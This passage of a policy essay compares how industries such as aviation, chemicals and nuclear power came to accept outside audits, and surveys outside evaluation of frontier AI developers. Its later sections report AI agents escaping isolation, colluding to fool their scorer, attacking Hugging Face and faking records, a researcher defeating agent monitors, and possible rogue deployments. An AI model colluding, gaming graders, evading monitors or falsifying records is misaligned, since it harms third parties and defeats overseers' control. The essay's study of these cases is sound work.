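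Government auditors had already found that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems, much as the ritual view would predict. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the aircraft, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors objected to plans for less direct supervision. They wrote that trusting a company under financial pressure to always judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature".

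Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and not every investigation was as critical. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation heard from experts who thought that certifying the 737 MAX as a new aircraft, instead of a new version of an old one, would not have made it safer. The FAA also delegated work to manufacturers between 2010 and 2018, when American airlines had only one passenger death. The evidence shows that the FAA delegated too much on this aircraft and supervised Boeing too little, but not that all delegation is dangerous.

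The FAA let American airlines fly the 737 MAX again in November 2020, after changes to its design and to pilot training. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the next month. It had previously encouraged the FAA to delegate, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the act kept the system but tightened it. Senator Cantwell's office's *Division V*, a summary of the law, lists the main changes:

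- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it and can remove them.
- The FAA cannot delegate work on critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.
- Supervisors who harass or threaten authorised representatives face penalties, and employees who report safety problems have more protection.
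- FAA employees can no longer earn bonuses for meeting certification schedules set by manufacturers.

In September 2022 the FAA also began requiring manufacturers to investigate every allegation of interference and report the result, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. The agency had separately taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of that work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

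### Why physical products were easier to standardise

Boilers and electrical goods suited repeatable tests. Any competent inspector could raise the water pressure in a boiler to the same level and see whether the boiler held. Fire tests needed more preparation. In 1910, UL began studying how building columns resist fire, with a government laboratory, a group of insurers and ASTM. Their report, published in 1919, included a curve showing how hot a test furnace should be at each moment. Laboratories still use the curve to compare materials under the same conditions. A test on one sample is also informative about thousands of other units if the factory makes them all the same way, which PIP did not do.

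Failures were usually easy to see as well. Engineers could examine the wreckage of an exploded boiler and then change the rules for plates, joints or valves. Lead paint and faulty implants were harder to catch because the damage could develop slowly and have other possible causes. Either product could meet a good standard on paper while already exposing people to danger.

Insurers greatly influenced the first two industries. They received claims from many owners, so they could see patterns that a single factory would miss. They could also charge more for risky equipment or refuse to cover it. Insurers do not seem to have had a similar effect on toy safety. Parents had little influence over factories they had never heard of, which may be why outside testing of toys needed a law.

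Aircraft have visible failures, experienced insurers and many well-established tests, but these advantages did not cover every part of the 737 MAX. Engineers can measure the force that breaks a wing, but it is harder to test how quickly a surprised pilot will understand several alarms at once. After the 737 MAX crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses inadequate. Better methods for testing those responses probably existed, but the certification process did not require them.

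## What pushes an industry from self-regulation to outside audit

An industry may accept outside checks because of a disaster, the threat of a law, or demand from buyers and insurers. Auditors may lobby for more auditing, and leading companies may want their rivals to follow rules the leaders already follow. These causes often coincide. When the New York Stock Exchange began requiring audits in 1932, the market had crashed, investors wanted reassurance, and Congress might have stepped in.

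### Auditing to avert a law

In a 2004 paper, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Michael Lenox called government regulation "the most obvious" threat that leads companies to regulate themselves. A company can respond to that threat by doing so before legislators act.

Suppose a law would cost a company 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, so the company's expected cost is 5. An outside audit costs 3 but reassures legislators enough to cut the chance of a law to 10 per cent. With the audit, the expected cost is 4, made up of 3 for the audit and 1 for the remaining risk, so the company buys it. If the chance of a law had been only 20 per cent, the expected cost without an audit would have been 2. The audit would have raised it to 4, so the company would have done nothing.

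*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) extends the theory to include the consumers who want the law. They must spend time and money to get it passed, and companies can discourage them by voluntarily offering part of what they want. If a law would be worth 10 to consumers but cost them 4 to obtain, a voluntary measure worth 7 is enough to stop them, because the law would add only 3. Consumers are also better off in this example, since the law would have left them with 6 after their costs.

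The example assumes that consumers can tell what the voluntary measure is worth. If they think it is worth 7 when it is worth 2, the company has avoided the law by misleading them, and a weak audit could help it mislead them.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by reducing their releases. This supports the theory, although conservationists can also put pressure on companies directly, as customers or neighbours.

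A company has less reason to buy an audit on its own when a law would apply to its whole industry. Suppose ten companies face the law, and each one that buys an audit reduces the law's chance of passing by 4 percentage points. If all ten buy audits, the chance falls from 50 to 10 per cent and each company's expected cost, including the audit, falls from 5 to 4, as before. But a company acting alone would pay 3 for an audit that reduced its expected cost from the law by only 0.4, so each would prefer to leave the audits to the other nine. A trade association can solve this problem by making audits a condition of membership, if it is willing to expel members that refuse.

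Voluntary measures can also replace a law without preventing the harm. American electric utilities opposed regulation of the toxic ash left by burning coal and adopted a voluntary plan for managing it. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. However, political opposition had already stalled the rules, so the plan may not have been what stopped them.

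### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so even a careful company suffered from its competitors' accidents. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

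The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but set no limits on pollution. Members chose their own targets, assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one by 2000, when King and Lenox published the first large test of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

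King and Lenox used the reports that factories must send to the EPA on their toxic chemical releases. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each facility, they estimated the pollution expected from its size and type of production, then measured how far its actual pollution was above or below that level.

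Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect if they had the most reputation to lose. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself over time found no significant difference. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about saying that the programme made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

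Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their pollution more carefully. The industry as a whole also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period. Lenox attributed this cut mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Later research supported the unfavourable finding on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to account for which companies chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

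The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 per cent reduction. A second method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies may therefore follow a voluntary safety code when it protects them too.

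King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who could find out what members were doing and penalise those that did too little. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, moved partly in that direction by replacing its old codes with a management system and making third-party certification compulsory for members from 2005. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, auditors had to examine both headquarters and individual facilities, and companies had to report performance data for publication.

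Certification seems to have had little effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

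These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they count against the idea that adding an outsider is enough to fix a weak programme. The certificate showed that a company had a system for managing pollution and safety, but the company could earn it without meeting any particular limit on emissions. Similarly, Google's privacy assessors checked that a programme existed without tracing what happened to people's data.

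### Nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators created a stronger form of self-regulation after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already inspected them, but a presidential commission had told the industry to set and police higher standards of its own.

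By about 2010, INPO was inspecting each site every two years with a team of about 20 people, made up of permanent staff and engineers on loan from other operators. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5 and disclosed all the grades to the operators' chief executives at a private annual meeting. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others.

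Operators had practical reasons to take the grades seriously. Their shared insurer charged less for plants with better grades and expected operators to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems.

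INPO's influence became clear at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors had reported serious problems there from 1984, including employees sleeping at work. After the NRC ordered the plant to close, a panel convened by INPO strongly criticised the owner's plan to restart it, and several executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox thought peer inspection worked better in nuclear power than in chemicals because there were fewer companies, less competition and a government regulator that could punish offenders.

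American plants have not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but that can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC also strengthened its rules after 1979. INPO is also not strictly a third party. Its inspectors are independent of the plant they visit, but the industry funds INPO and supplies its board.

Peer inspection can also reduce what the government checks and what the public learns. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by congressional auditors, found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC also decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned operators privately.

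Newer companies are less committed to the arrangement. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said they might join later, and an adviser to one said it was too early to commit. The NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because its chair considered the industry's own safety culture so strong, but that argument will not apply to the newer companies if they stay outside INPO's programme.

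### A stalled drug law and an industry that asked for rules

Sometimes a disaster helps pass a law that legislators are already considering. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, and no law required it to do more. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

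A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933. In 1938, Congress passed a law requiring companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The companies still did the testing, so this was government review of the companies' own evidence, not an independent audit. A company could start selling a drug if the government did not object in time. Congress began requiring formal approval in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries.

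In the early 1920s the United States had no federal system for licensing pilots or certifying civilian aircraft. Crashes frightened passengers and investors, and a careful company could do little about careless ones. So leading companies asked Congress for federal rules, though no single disaster had prompted them. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Department of Commerce began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

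The aviation industry's request for federal rules is good evidence that businesses sometimes want regulation, but the industry's motives were probably mixed. The rules could make flying safer, reassure customers and impose costs on rivals.

### The historical cases compared

In the table, a "mandate" includes government certification and other compulsory outside checks as well as audits.

| Case | First outside checks | First shared standard | First mandate | Main trigger |
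|---|---|---|---|---|
| British company accounts | Members and shareholders acting as auditors, before 1844 | National accounting standards, from 1970 | 1844, repealed in 1856 and restored for most companies in 1900 | Complaints of fraud |
| American company accounts | Voluntary audits, before 1900 | Common practices, from the 1920s | 1933 for new share issues, 1934 for annual accounts | Stock market crash of 1929 |
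| American website privacy | Privacy seals, late 1990s | None for websites in general | None in general, but orders against individual companies from 2011 | Threat of regulation, then deception cases |
| Payment cards | Assessments under contract | Joint industry standard, 2004 | Nevada law, from 2010 | Card theft |
| American factory boilers | Insurers, from 1866 | Testing code, 1884, and full code, 1915 | Massachusetts rules, 1908 | Brockton explosion of 1905 |
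| American electrical goods | Insurers' laboratory, 1894 | National Electrical Code, 1897 | City and state rules, introduced gradually | Insurers' fire losses |
| American children's products | Not generally required before 2008 | Voluntary toy standard, decades earlier | 2008 law | Lead-paint recalls of 2007 |
| New medicines in the United States | Reviews by the American Medical Association, from 1905 | United States Pharmacopeia, 1820 | 1938 law | Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 |
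| American aircraft | Mostly after the 1926 law | Federal rules under that law | 1926 law | Industry's request |
| American chemical plants (Responsible Care) | Voluntary reviews, from 1996 | Industry codes, 1989 | No law, but a condition of association membership from 2005 | Bhopal leak of 1984 |
| American nuclear plants (peer inspection) | Government inspectors before 1979, then INPO | Federal rules, then INPO's own criteria | Federal licensing before 1979, but no law requires INPO membership | Three Mile Island accident of 1979 |

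A disaster, scandal or market crash was the main trigger in seven of the eleven cases. In five of those seven (boilers, medicines, nuclear power and both histories of company accounts), outsiders were already checking some companies or products. Crises therefore seem more likely to extend outside checks, or make them compulsory, than to create them. Insurers and buyers paid for some of the earliest checks, but usually left out companies that could do business without them.

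These cases are famous largely because they produced lasting institutions, and people writing about AI audits choose them for that reason. Estimating how often disasters lead to audits would also require counting the disasters that did not, which few histories of auditing do. Few also count the industries that avoided a law by regulating themselves, because a law that never passed leaves little for historians to study.

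Selective accounts can also exaggerate the importance of a crisis. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, says that older assurance professions usually developed in response to market failures and crises. It says investors before 1933 had no standardised way to verify companies' financial claims. Standards were looser then, but most American public companies already had an auditor.

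### Insurers, buyers and accidents in AI

Some of these pressures now apply to AI companies. When an insurer excludes harm caused by AI from its ordinary policies, companies that use AI must bear the risk or look for separate cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) to audits against a standard it developed. This resembles boiler insurance in the 1860s, when one company sold both the inspection and the policy.

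A boiler insurer lost money if its inspector missed a crack. An AI auditor has the same reason to be careful only if it shares the cost of claims. Boiler insurers could also learn from many explosions, whereas an insurer of AI agents has a short record of claims, from systems that may since have changed. AI auditors need insurance themselves. Fathom argues that insurers have little basis for covering evaluators because nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm.

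Insurance is also a weak check on the largest dangers. The nuclear insurer that rewards good INPO grades covers damage to the operators' own plants, and American law limits what operators owe the public after an accident. A similar insurance policy for AI might cover losses from a customer-service agent that promises refunds it should not, but not losses from a biological attack that a model made easier. The insurer would then have a financial reason to ask for an audit of the agent's promises, but not of the information about pathogens that the model can provide.

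Governments could make insurance matter more. Brundage and colleagues want them to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, so that companies know whether they are covered. The researchers also propose procurement rules that would be strictest for uses such as health and defence. In January 2026 these were still recommendations.

According to Fathom's interviews with companies that use AI, private buyers also want assurance but have trouble finding it and judging its quality. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". If so, demand may grow without rewarding the best auditors, much as it did with privacy seals. Fathom and Brown want more independent assurance, and Brown's firm sells it, so their account of demand needs supporting evidence of what buyers pay for.

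Investors have a reason to want safety audits when an accident could drive away a developer's customers or lead to lawsuits. But they may also profit if the developer releases its models sooner. The agency argument works well for audits of company accounts because fraud takes money from investors. Investors would bear much less of the harm from a dangerous model, so their demand for safety audits could fall well short of what the public needs.

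The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, could push the AI industry towards outside audit, as earlier accidents pushed other industries. It was serious enough for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to conduct an inquiry. Organisations were already asking NTIA for AI audits in 2023, so the incident did not start the movement for them, but it may have made developers or legislators act sooner.

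### Why developers might support audit laws

OpenAI and Anthropic have supported California's laws on AI auditors. This is a bigger change for OpenAI, which favoured voluntary commitments in 2023, than for Anthropic, which had already recommended mandatory testing.

A developer that already pays for audits loses little when they become compulsory. Rivals that have avoided audits must now pay for them too, and can no longer use the savings to undercut it. Large companies can also bear the cost more easily than small ones, unless the law exempts small companies.

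A developer may support a mild law to avoid a harsh one. If it faces a 50 per cent chance of a law costing 10, it would do better to accept a law that certainly costs 4, provided that the milder law prevents the harsher one. An audit mandate could also make the developer's safety claims more believable to customers. And the company's leaders may think that frontier AI is dangerous and that no developer should be free to skip an audit.

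A developer could have any of these motives for publicly supporting a law. Responsible Care attracted both companies with good reputations to protect and companies that polluted more than their competitors, so membership alone was weak evidence of why a company had joined. The amendments that each developer requested from legislators would be better evidence of its motives. A developer that mainly wanted to bind its rivals might accept strict audits but oppose exemptions for smaller companies. One that mainly wanted to avoid a harsher law would be more likely to ask for narrow audits, or for a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

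### Evidence that could separate the causes

The Illinois audit mandate covers only large frontier developers, and the first audits are not due until January 2028, so comparing them with smaller developers could help show whether the law or market pressure leads companies to get audited. If smaller developers buy equally thorough audits, customers or insurers are probably the reason. If only the covered companies buy them, and only shortly before the deadline, the law is the more likely reason. The two groups would need to have similar customers, since large developers may face more demand for audits even without the law.

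Failed bills could also help test whether companies adopt voluntary audits to avert legislation. If they do, some should cut back on these audits when a serious proposal collapses, because they no longer need to impress legislators. Audits that customers want should continue. Researchers could look for the same pattern if a court struck down a state law or Congress overrode it.

The best evidence that insurance pushes companies toward outside audit would be that insurers charge audited companies much less, and that companies needing cover buy more audits as a result. An insurer that asks for a certificate but charges everyone the same is probably not learning much from it. To measure the effect of accidents, researchers could compare the audits that developers buy before and after an incident in places where no new law is under discussion.

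Auditors' influence would be easiest to see in the details of legislation. Accountants helped persuade Congress in 1933 to use private auditors instead of government employees, but many companies were already hiring private auditors. If AI auditors win requirements that buyers, insurers and safety researchers do not want, the most likely explanation would be the auditors' own interests.

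## What AI developers have let outsiders check so far

Frontier developers began letting outsiders examine their systems before any law required it. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that both their own staff and outside experts would test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which state what dangers a company will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Neither set of promises specified what a company had to show an outsider.

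Developers also publish system cards, which accompany a new model and summarise its tests. Safety frameworks and system cards are first-party assurance, but they give outsiders some claims to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) added safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case suits an outside reviewer better than a list of test scores because the reviewer can look for the weakest step in the argument.

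### What an auditor can conclude at each assurance level

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed are useful for judging outside reviews, because each level specifies what the auditor still has to take on trust. Suppose again that a developer says its new model cannot give anyone expert help with a biological weapon.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests several versions of one system and can switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The auditor may also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The developer supplies some documents, a few interviews and written statements about how it trained the model, and the auditor largely accepts them. After three weeks, the auditor could report finding no sign that the model gives expert help. A more skilled tester might still get that help, and the developer might have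 a more dangerous model that it did not mention. Brundage and colleagues guess that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and they acknowledge that some other professions would not call it an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor spends months on the work and relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, reads its unredacted safety cases and incident records, and checks that the model under test is the one customers use. The auditor could confirm that the developer's biologists got the results it published and that the company followed its own rules for release. This would expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the unexamined parts of the company resemble the examined ones, and that nobody is actively lying. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

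At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, can question any decision and have access to the training data. Automated tools alert them when a model changes or when the company uses a large amount of computing power. They could report that the developer had not secretly trained another large model, including one with more knowledge of pathogens. That assurance still depends on the monitoring tools working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

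AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several separate teams would make surprise inspections, take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. The goal is enough confidence to verify a treaty between rival countries. Someone could still have invented a way to evade the audit that the auditors had not considered. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, partly because nobody can reliably account for all of a developer's computing.

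### Outside testing at the end of 2025

Most outside evaluators fell short of even AAL-1 when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Evaluators who got a model before release usually had a few weeks with it, and sometimes only days. Some found that the developer had updated the model halfway through their tests, or switched them to a weaker version when its computers were busy. Companies often refused to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could make the next round of tests too easy.

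The public learned little about this work because the contracts were usually confidential and some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Evaluators mostly tested what models could do, especially in biology, chemistry and hacking, and seldom looked at how the companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Most tests also happened only once, although developers kept changing their products.

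OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before release. Any developer could decline to invite an evaluator back, which gave evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

The survey relies partly on its authors' own experience, because so little of the evidence is public, and several of them work for evaluators.

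The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Some of this testing included chains of thought and internal documents. The two bodies found safety problems that the developers then fixed, which is good evidence that outside testing can improve a product even when it is voluntary.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. A criminal could retrain such a model to make it more dangerous, so OpenAI had tried this itself. The outsiders read drafts of its risk assessment and recommended changes. They reviewed OpenAI's methods as well as the model, which was unusual at the time.

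OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. A competitor has the expertise and computing power that many independent evaluators lack, but it could gain from embarrassing its rival or from an unspoken agreement to be lenient.

The non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might secretly undermine the work people gave them. METR read the company's test results and its descriptions of how it used and safeguarded the models. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom worked at METR, count this among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four grades. METR warned that its process would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

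### METR's reviews in early 2026

METR's next reviews show more clearly what an outsider can add. METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Because METR had seen the full text, it could also tell the public something about the redactions.

A less favourable review, published in May, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR's outside review improved Anthropic's public argument, which a simple pass or fail would not have done.

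That spring METR also completed a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most earlier reviews began only after a company released a product, so they could miss models that only its staff used. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or stopped the company from shutting it down.

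For part of the study, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors can read much of an AI agent's reasoning, and they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought the same attack would be very hard for current models.

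In the progress report, METR calls this study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. METR wrote the report for its donors, so this is not a neutral judgement. But the study did cover four competing developers and their unreleased models, which a typical evaluator could not have done a few months earlier.

### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit known flaws in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a system for downloading software. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together to fool the program that they expected to score them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scoring worked.

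METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices. The original plan was for two days, with about 285 records of what individual agents had done, selected by OpenAI. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more records. In total, they spent six days on site, received about 1,300 records that included the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

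METR estimated that the agents in the final, larger collection of records had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. It also found that agents had faked small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records, as experiments in hiding what they had done. An investigator with only OpenAI's first selection would have had much less reason to be confident about the scale of the attack or the reliability of the evidence.

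OpenAI kept control of other parts of the inquiry. It set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned repairs would work. The inquiry was not an audit in the strict sense, because nobody measured the company against any rule.

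According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, but not the main model, which OpenAI had shut down even for its own researchers.

METR also faced limits on what it could do with its evidence. It had too many records to read, so it left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that this had probably introduced errors. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the work used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could tell readers about important redactions, and said that OpenAI had made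 none beyond those the report described.

METR also said it worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, it said, though it stood by its conclusions. Dependence on a developer's goodwill can therefore affect a report even when the developer cooperates and the evaluator takes no fee.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen it in advance and had no mandate to check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

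### Anthropic's wider access from October 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

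The terms still varied from one review to the next. Five days after the announcement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of the company's August report under an older agreement. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have redacted their review or stopped its publication. It did neither, but readers would not have known about the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

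A much deeper review followed in November, for which METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, computing records and the performance of unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

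The review also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not exactly false, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and nobody could have discovered this by testing the model.

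METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help Anthropic's competitors. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. This is better than undisclosed redactions, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

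The November review resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal data. However, METR examined one question rather than the company's safety practices in general, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The review probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues had thought AAL-2 might be feasible by mid-2026.

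### A small group of evaluators

METR did most of this work. It says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, but Brundage and colleagues estimated that it had only about 21 to 50 staff. They also estimated that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If METR made a systematic mistake or lost access to a major developer, few organisations could replace it quickly.

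In December 2025 eight groups, including METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Another founder, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is a non-profit that wants every frontier developer to have effective outside audits. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI and led the paper that proposed the assurance levels.

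In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank that will run trial audits with companies and build tools for auditors. It does not plan to become a large audit firm. One tool rates the quality of a safety test, so an auditor could vouch for a developer's private tests without publishing the questions. AVERI's donors include the insurer AIUC and some current and former employees of frontier developers, but no single donor provides most of its money. Brundage calls the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, an early "bronze standard" because auditors will need something more detailed and demanding.

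### Voluntary progress on the developers' terms

Supporters of the demand view can point to rapid progress. In December 2025, the typical evaluator had no more access than an ordinary customer. By November 2026, METR had worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and had published criticism of Anthropic's safety arguments, though no American audit mandate had yet taken effect.

Although this progress came without a mandate, it does not show that customers, investors or insurers were willing to pay for outside review. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, and OpenAI opened its records after an embarrassing incident. Both companies also knew that legislators were taking an interest. Illinois enacted its audit mandate in July 2026, before both the OpenAI inquiry and Anthropic's October announcement.

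Supporters of mandatory outside review would point out that developers still choose the evaluator, influence the questions, redact the findings and can end the arrangement. The most thorough published reviews cover two companies that were already unusually willing to cooperate, so they show little about developers that prefer to keep outsiders away. A law could require those developers to allow reviews as well.

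AI companies do not always drop evaluators that criticise them. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and had more access by October. OpenAI responded to complaints about its data by supplying more data. These are only two cases, and METR did not tell either company to delay a profitable product.

A mandate alone might not produce much better audits. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack, gives her personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She worries that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science, because companies make few standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove.

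The most informative test of voluntary review will come when an outsider reports a problem that is expensive to act on, for example that a finished model is too dangerous to release. Voluntary review will look much stronger if the developer delays the model, lets the evaluator publish and invites it back. If the finding stays private or the evaluator loses access, it will be hard to argue against making review compulsory.

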